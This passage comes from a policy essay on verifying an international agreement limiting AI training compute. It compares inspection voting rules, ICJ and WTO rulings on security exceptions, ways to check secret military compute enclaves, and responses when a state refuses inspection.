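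The draft sets these limits:

- A state must acknowledge another party's concern within 36 hours and answer it within five days.
- Once the council calls for an inspection, the state must grant access within 24 hours. Officials may search people and vehicles leaving the site in the meantime.
- Both the inspected state and the state that asked for the inspection must approve the inspectors.
- No party has to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year, unless the council agrees to change the limit.

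The 24 hours begin only after the council agrees, and the council has no deadline for agreeing. The limit of 20 is generous by historical standards. Daley recalls that in 1963 the Soviet Union offered three inspections a year under a proposed ban on all nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven, and they never agreed on a number. Daley considers each figure a political judgment about how much uncertainty a government should accept.

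MIRI's draft relies mainly on continuous monitoring of declared sites, which limits the damage from the veto over inspections. Training runs above 10²² operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the facility, so either country could block a run at a declared site. But the accused power could block the inspection of a suspected secret site, which would give a state that wanted to cheat an obvious reason to use one.

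The veto could also weaken monitoring at declared sites, because either council member can veto the decisions of the draft's technical body. If the United States refused to let inspectors check a military cluster, it could also veto an order to switch off the unverified chips.

| Agreement | Votes needed | Can the accused state vote? | If the members can't agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical Weapons Convention | 31 of 41 to stop an inspection | No | The inspection goes ahead |
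| Nuclear test ban treaty | 30 of 51 to start an inspection | No | No inspection |
| 2015 Iran deal | 5 of 8 to advise Iran on how to resolve the concern | Yes | No advice, though members could still seek renewed sanctions |
| MIRI's draft | Consensus to start an inspection | Yes, if it sits on the council | No inspection |

The chemical weapons rule is the best of these for inspectors in an AI agreement. A leading AI power would also find it the hardest to accept, because an accused state would need 31 other governments to side with it within 12 hours to block an inspection.

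### Can a council decide fast enough?

Even a well-designed vote might come too late. Under the assumptions used earlier, a campus with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in 29 days. The developer could complete 83 percent of that run during the 24-day Iran procedure, and 17 percent under the chemical weapons deadlines, which allow about five days between the shortest permitted notice and access.

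If the limit were 10²⁴ operations, as in MIRI's draft, the same campus could finish a run of that size in about seven hours, before the chemical weapons council would have to vote.

An AI agreement would therefore need rules for the period before a decision. The rules could require the operator to preserve its records and slow the connections between its chips enough to prevent large-scale training. The armed forces could then keep using their finished models during the dispute.

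A state might reasonably fear that a rival would make accusations just to disrupt its military training runs. The test ban treaty offers a partial solution. Its council could suspend an abusive accuser's right to request inspections or to sit on the council, according to the text published by the CTBTO, the organization preparing to enforce the ban. A rival might still accept that penalty for a few days' disruption, so an annual limit on requests would also help.

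### May a court review a security claim?

A vote to inspect does not settle whether an exemption is valid. The state might still insist that the treaty allows it to keep inspectors out of a closed hall. An international court could interpret the treaty, but only if the parties had given it jurisdiction. The test ban treaty, for example, lets parties take disputes to the International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's main court, by mutual consent.

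How much a court can review depends heavily on the wording of the exception. In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the ICJ considered a treaty that allowed each country to take measures "necessary" to protect its essential security interests. The court held that it could decide whether a measure was necessary, because the treaty did not refer to what a party "considers" necessary. It rejected the security justification for American attacks on Nicaraguan ports and for a trade embargo. The United States had already withdrawn from the case, and it later vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply.

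The ICJ took a similar approach in 2023, in a case about Iranian assets that the United States had frozen. It allowed the United States some discretion but held that the government had to show the measure was necessary, and that it had failed to do so.

*Djibouti v. France* (2008) involved a clause much more favorable to the state. Djibouti wanted a French judge's file on the death of a French magistrate. A treaty between the two countries let France refuse if it "considers" that handing over evidence would harm its security or other essential interests. The file contained intelligence documents, and the judge decided not to share it.

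France relied on a *self-judging clause*, which lets the state invoking it decide whether its conditions are met. The ICJ still held that France had to use the clause in good faith. The court accepted the French judge's reasons, so France could keep the file, but it found that France had broken the treaty by not giving Djibouti those reasons.

A similar rule for AI would be modestly useful because a state would have to explain why it had closed a hall to inspectors, who could compare the explanation with the hall's size and the contract's date. But a tribunal that reviewed only whether the state had acted in good faith would probably accept an overcautious explanation, even if the exemption covered far too much.

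### What trade panels have decided

The World Trade Organization (WTO) has tested a third kind of wording. Its main agreement on trade in goods, GATT, lets a member take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests, but only in listed circumstances, such as "war or other emergency in international relations."

In 2019 a WTO panel issued the first ruling on this exception, in a dispute over Russian restrictions on Ukrainian goods crossing Russia. Russia argued that the exception was entirely self-judging, and the United States supported it. Inside U.S. Trade's *Latest WTO panel report gives U.S. little window for win* reports that the panel rejected the argument. It divided the decision between itself and the state:

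- The panel decides whether a war or emergency exists.
- The state identifies its security interests, in good faith and clearly enough for the panel to understand them.
- The panel checks that the measure could plausibly protect those interests.
- The state decides whether the measure is necessary.

Russia won under this test because its relations with Ukraine since 2014 plainly amounted to an emergency. The Los Angeles Times' *Trump has cited national security to justify tariffs* (2019) explained that the ruling affirmed both the right to restrict trade for security reasons and the WTO's authority to review the claim. The WTO's director-general, Roberto Azevêdo, called such rulings a "very dangerous development."

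The United States lost a WTO case on similar reasoning in December 2022. China, Turkey, Norway and Switzerland had challenged its tariffs on steel and aluminum, according to the Wilson Center's *Recent WTO Ruling Against the United States Highlights Challenges in Dispute Resolution*. The US government said the imports threatened national security. Alexander (2023) writes that the panel again asserted its power to review such claims. The panel found that a worldwide glut of metal was not an emergency comparable to war.

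A December 2023 ruling conflicts with the earlier one less than Trade Law Daily's *WTO Says Turkey's Retaliatory Duties on US Section 232 Measures Violate Global Trade Rules* (2023) suggests. The article reports that another panel accepted that the United States had imposed the metal tariffs for national security reasons, and says that this "cuts against" the earlier ruling. The later panel had to decide whether the tariffs were ordinary protection for domestic industry, which would have given Turkey a right to retaliate. It found that the United States had sought to use the security exception, but did not find that the exception justified the tariffs.

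These cases did not test the listed circumstance closest to a defense contract, which covers trade in goods that directly or indirectly supply a military establishment. Pinchis-Paulsen, Saggi and Mavroidis note in *The National Security Exception at the WTO* that, when they wrote, every WTO dispute over the exception had concerned only war and emergencies, so no panel had decided how much military business would make a commercial product a security matter. If an AI agreement borrowed the military-supply wording, a developer that sold one model to the Pentagon might claim that its whole training cluster indirectly supplied the armed forces.

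### The American reply

The United States has never accepted that a trade panel can review its security claims. An American diplomat called the 2019 ruling "unpersuasive" and said the WTO should have accepted that the exception is self-judging, according to the Washington Examiner's *US objects to WTO ruling limiting national security justification for tariffs*. The Biden administration took the same position when it lost in 2022.

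The Trump administration went further in March 2026, asking WTO members to adopt an official interpretation that would let each state judge both whether its action was necessary and whether a listed circumstance existed. A panel hearing a security claim would only "note the invocation." *The Trump and Biden Administrations' Proposals on the WTO Security Exceptions* (International Economic Law and Policy Blog, 2026) quotes the proposal, in which the administration argues that litigation is "futile" because no government would withdraw a measure it considers essential to its security.

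The US paper says that many members have expressed similar views. But *The Conundrum of the Essential Security Exception*, by the law firm Akin Gump, found the United States largely alone in insisting that the exception is entirely beyond review. Governments often resist review of their own measures without wanting every other government to be free of it.

The United States has also blocked appointments to the Appellate Body, which hears WTO appeals, for years (Law360, *US Blocks WTO Appellate Body Selection For 100th Time*). A country that loses before a panel can therefore stop the ruling from taking effect by appealing to a body with no members. The United States did this with the metal tariffs. *IRA Panel Ruling and the Crisis of WTO Reform* (Naidu, 2026) reports that the United States did so again in 2026 after losing a dispute over clean energy subsidies, although it had not raised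 a security defense in that case.

An AI agreement would be vulnerable to the same tactic if its tribunal needed new members every few years and any party could block appointments. A state could then disable the tribunal before it reviewed that state's exemptions. To prevent this, the agreement could keep members in office until they were replaced, or let a neutral official fill vacancies.

### Checking a claim without seeing the secret

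Courts and councils could rule more easily, and states might fear them less, if someone could check the facts without exposing military work. A court or council would need to know how many chips a closed room holds, whether they match the contract, and whether they could have carried out a forbidden run. It would rarely need to know what a military model does.

Experts acceptable to both sides could inspect the disputed room and report only their conclusion. International inspectorates already let states object to individual inspectors, but no international panel is cleared to examine the classified AI work of both the United States and China. Daley suggests a cleared or jointly trusted panel for a related task, testing how well monitoring methods work. That panel would keep its methods secret but publish its conclusions and the remaining uncertainty. A panel on exemptions could do the same.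 Its members would still remember what they saw, so states would probably insist on experts from neutral countries and limit where they could go.

A reviewer could also read the defense contract in private, as judges sometimes do with secret records, and confirm the rooms, dates and number of chips it covers without revealing the military purpose. But a contract shows only what the developer promised to do, so someone would still have to check that the developer was using the chips for that work.

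A power meter outside the enclave could help settle a disputed claim. Records from the chips would be more informative but easier to fake. MIRI warns in its draft that current remote monitoring technology probably has security flaws that chip owners could exploit.

The most ambitious method would use the shared data center that Harack and colleagues propose. For a disputed enclave, it might work like this:

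1. Tamper-resistant equipment makes sealed records of the enclave's computing.
2. The state sends encrypted samples of those records to the shared data center.
3. A program that both sides have read repeats some of the work and checks that the results match.
4. The program reports only whether the records are consistent with permitted use.

The method resembles an *information barrier*, a device for checking nuclear warheads. It measures a warhead's radiation but shows inspectors only a pass or fail, so they learn nothing about the design. Britain and Norway have built and tested prototypes. An AI version would be harder to build because computing records vary far more than the radiation from one object, and because a state could omit work from the records before anyone checked them.

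| Method | What it could establish | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Mutually acceptable experts | The number of chips and the boundary of the enclave | Such inspectors exist in other fields, but not for classified AI work |
| Private reading of the contract | The declared rooms, dates and number of chips | Usable now if the state agrees |
| Power measurements | Whether the enclave uses much more electricity than declared | Usable now, but can't identify the work |
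| Chip records | How much training took place | Not yet secure enough against a determined state |
| Shared data center | Whether records match permitted work | Proposed |

Until a shared data center is ready, states would have to rely on the simpler methods. A contract review and a power meter could together expose a false claim that a site with 50,000 training chips was an enclave of 2,000, though they could not show whether a real enclave of that size had been used for a small but forbidden run.

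Even a yes-or-no answer can leak information if inspectors ask often enough. Daley notes that a series of narrow reports might reveal how often a laboratory runs experiments or how reliable its chips are. Researchers have measured and reduced such leaks in six limited verification tasks, but have not shown that the approach would work against a state with satellites and spies. An agreement could reduce the risk by fixing the schedule and wording of the reports in advance.

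### What should follow a refusal?

A state might refuse every check. If nothing happened as a result, it would have little reason to cooperate the next time.

The mildest response would be to require substitute evidence, as both the chemical weapons and test ban treaties do when a state restricts access. For an AI enclave, this could be power readings, chip purchase records or a confidential review of the contract. Substitutes protect real secrets, and a state's claim of exemption would be hard to believe if it rejected all of them.

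The next step would be an *adverse inference*, in which the decider treats withheld evidence as unfavorable to the party that withheld it. International courts have been cautious about this. In the *Corfu Channel* case (1949), Britain cited naval secrecy in refusing to give the ICJ orders it had issued to its warships, and the court did not hold the refusal against it. However, the same judgment contains a principle that fits a closed data center very well: when one state has exclusive control of the place where the evidence is, the other side may rely more freely on circumstantial evidence.

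An AI agreement could remove the doubt by specifying in advance what the parties would infer from a refusal. If a state refused all substitutes for inspection, they could assume that the exempt chips had spent every hour on forbidden training. Under the earlier assumptions, 2,000 chips could have performed about 2 percent of a 10²⁶ run in a month, while 100,000 could have finished it. The inference would therefore be much more serious for a campus than for a small enclave, and a state that had kept to its cap would have little to fear. With a limit of 10²⁴ operations, though, even an honest state with a small enclave would soon appear to have broken the limit, and it would need some way to produce evidence that cleared it.

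The parties could also suspend benefits. Under the test ban treaty, members could restrict the rights of a state that failed to correct a problem and refer the matter to the UN. Daley suggests graduated consequences, such as tougher inspections or the loss of reciprocal market access. For AI, access to new chips would be an obvious benefit to suspend, though suspending it would have little effect on a country that makes its own.

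Under MIRI's draft, the council could require more monitoring, take away hardware or call for sanctions. But it acts by consensus, so the United States and China could each block a finding against itself. The draft also lets a single party act on credible evidence of a serious violation, with cyberattacks or military strikes as a last resort, and the council would review the action afterward. This is a serious danger in disputes over exemptions, because a state that suspects a violation at a closed military cluster may conclude that its only remedy is force, which the other side cannot veto.

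The Iran nuclear deal handled vetoes more cleverly. Under Resolution 2231, UN sanctions would return after a complaint of serious noncompliance unless the Security Council voted to keep them lifted. A permanent member could veto that vote, so a veto would help restore the sanctions. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025, and the sanctions returned that September, though Russia and China rejected the move as invalid. An AI agreement could likewise suspend benefits automatically unless the other parties voted to continue them. A veto could not then block the suspension, but a powerful state could still refuse to recognize it.

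A final option would give other parties a matching right. In December 2024 the Biden administration proposed something similar for trade. No panel would review the security claim, but a country harmed by the measure could seek "rebalancing," such as permission to withdraw trade benefits it had granted. The March 2026 proposal left this idea out of its passage on security, and the International Economic Law and Policy Blog asked whether the Trump administration still supported it.

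The simplest version for AI would let every party exempt as many chips as the state that refused inspection did. That would be fair between governments but could destroy the agreement. If one country exempted 50,000 chips and nine others did the same, half a million chips would go uninspected. The other parties could instead match the refusal by withholding something else, such as chip sales or access to their own inspection data. Countries with few data centers would gain almost nothing from a right to exempt chips, but they might be able to withhold minerals, electricity or land that a developer needed.

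### Would major powers accept binding review?

The United States or China might refuse to join an agreement that let an outside body overrule its security claims. Both might join if each state judged its own claims, but they might then exempt the clusters that mattered most.

Supporters of self-judging clauses can point out that the United States ignored the ICJ's ruling against it in the Nicaragua case and left the WTO rulings against its metal tariffs unresolved. On this view, binding review adds conflict without changing what governments do, and an agreement that includes the leading AI powers is better than a stricter one that doesn't. Self-judging claims also hurt a government politically, since other governments can see who makes them and how often.

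Supporters of review reply that a state is more likely to abuse an exception if nobody can question it. Naidu argues that the American proposal would create a "zone of immunity" for industrial policy that most developing countries could not use. The imbalance would be worse in an AI agreement, because the few countries with frontier developers would be the ones invoking the exception. Review can also help an honest state. After Russia won its case in 2019 and France kept its file in 2008, each could say that independent judges had accepted its security claim, which is more credible than its own assurance.

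The United States joined the Chemical Weapons Convention even though it had no veto over challenge inspections, so intrusive rules do not always keep major powers out. But Congress then authorized the President to refuse inspections, which the treaty does not allow. The test ban treaty makes inspections harder to start, and the Senate still rejected it in 1999, partly over doubts about verification, so the rule for voting on inspections was evidently not the only thing that mattered.

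The WTO's division of the question suggests a compromise. The state alone could decide whether its work was secret and whether it needed a closed room. An outside body could decide only matters of fact, such as whether the room's chips fit under the national cap and whether the room had grown. The government would have to let foreigners count the chips, or offer evidence that made counting unnecessary, but it would not have to let them judge its military needs.

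Letting an outside body count chips would be easier for a state to accept than full review, but it would still limit the state's freedom, because the body could find that there are too many. A government might accept the count if its rivals faced the same one and the penalty for refusal was known in advance. It would be much less likely to accept if it believed one secret training run could give it a lasting military lead. A tribunal could do little about that belief, and a government that held it would have reason to sign the agreement only if the exemption was large enough to allow the run.
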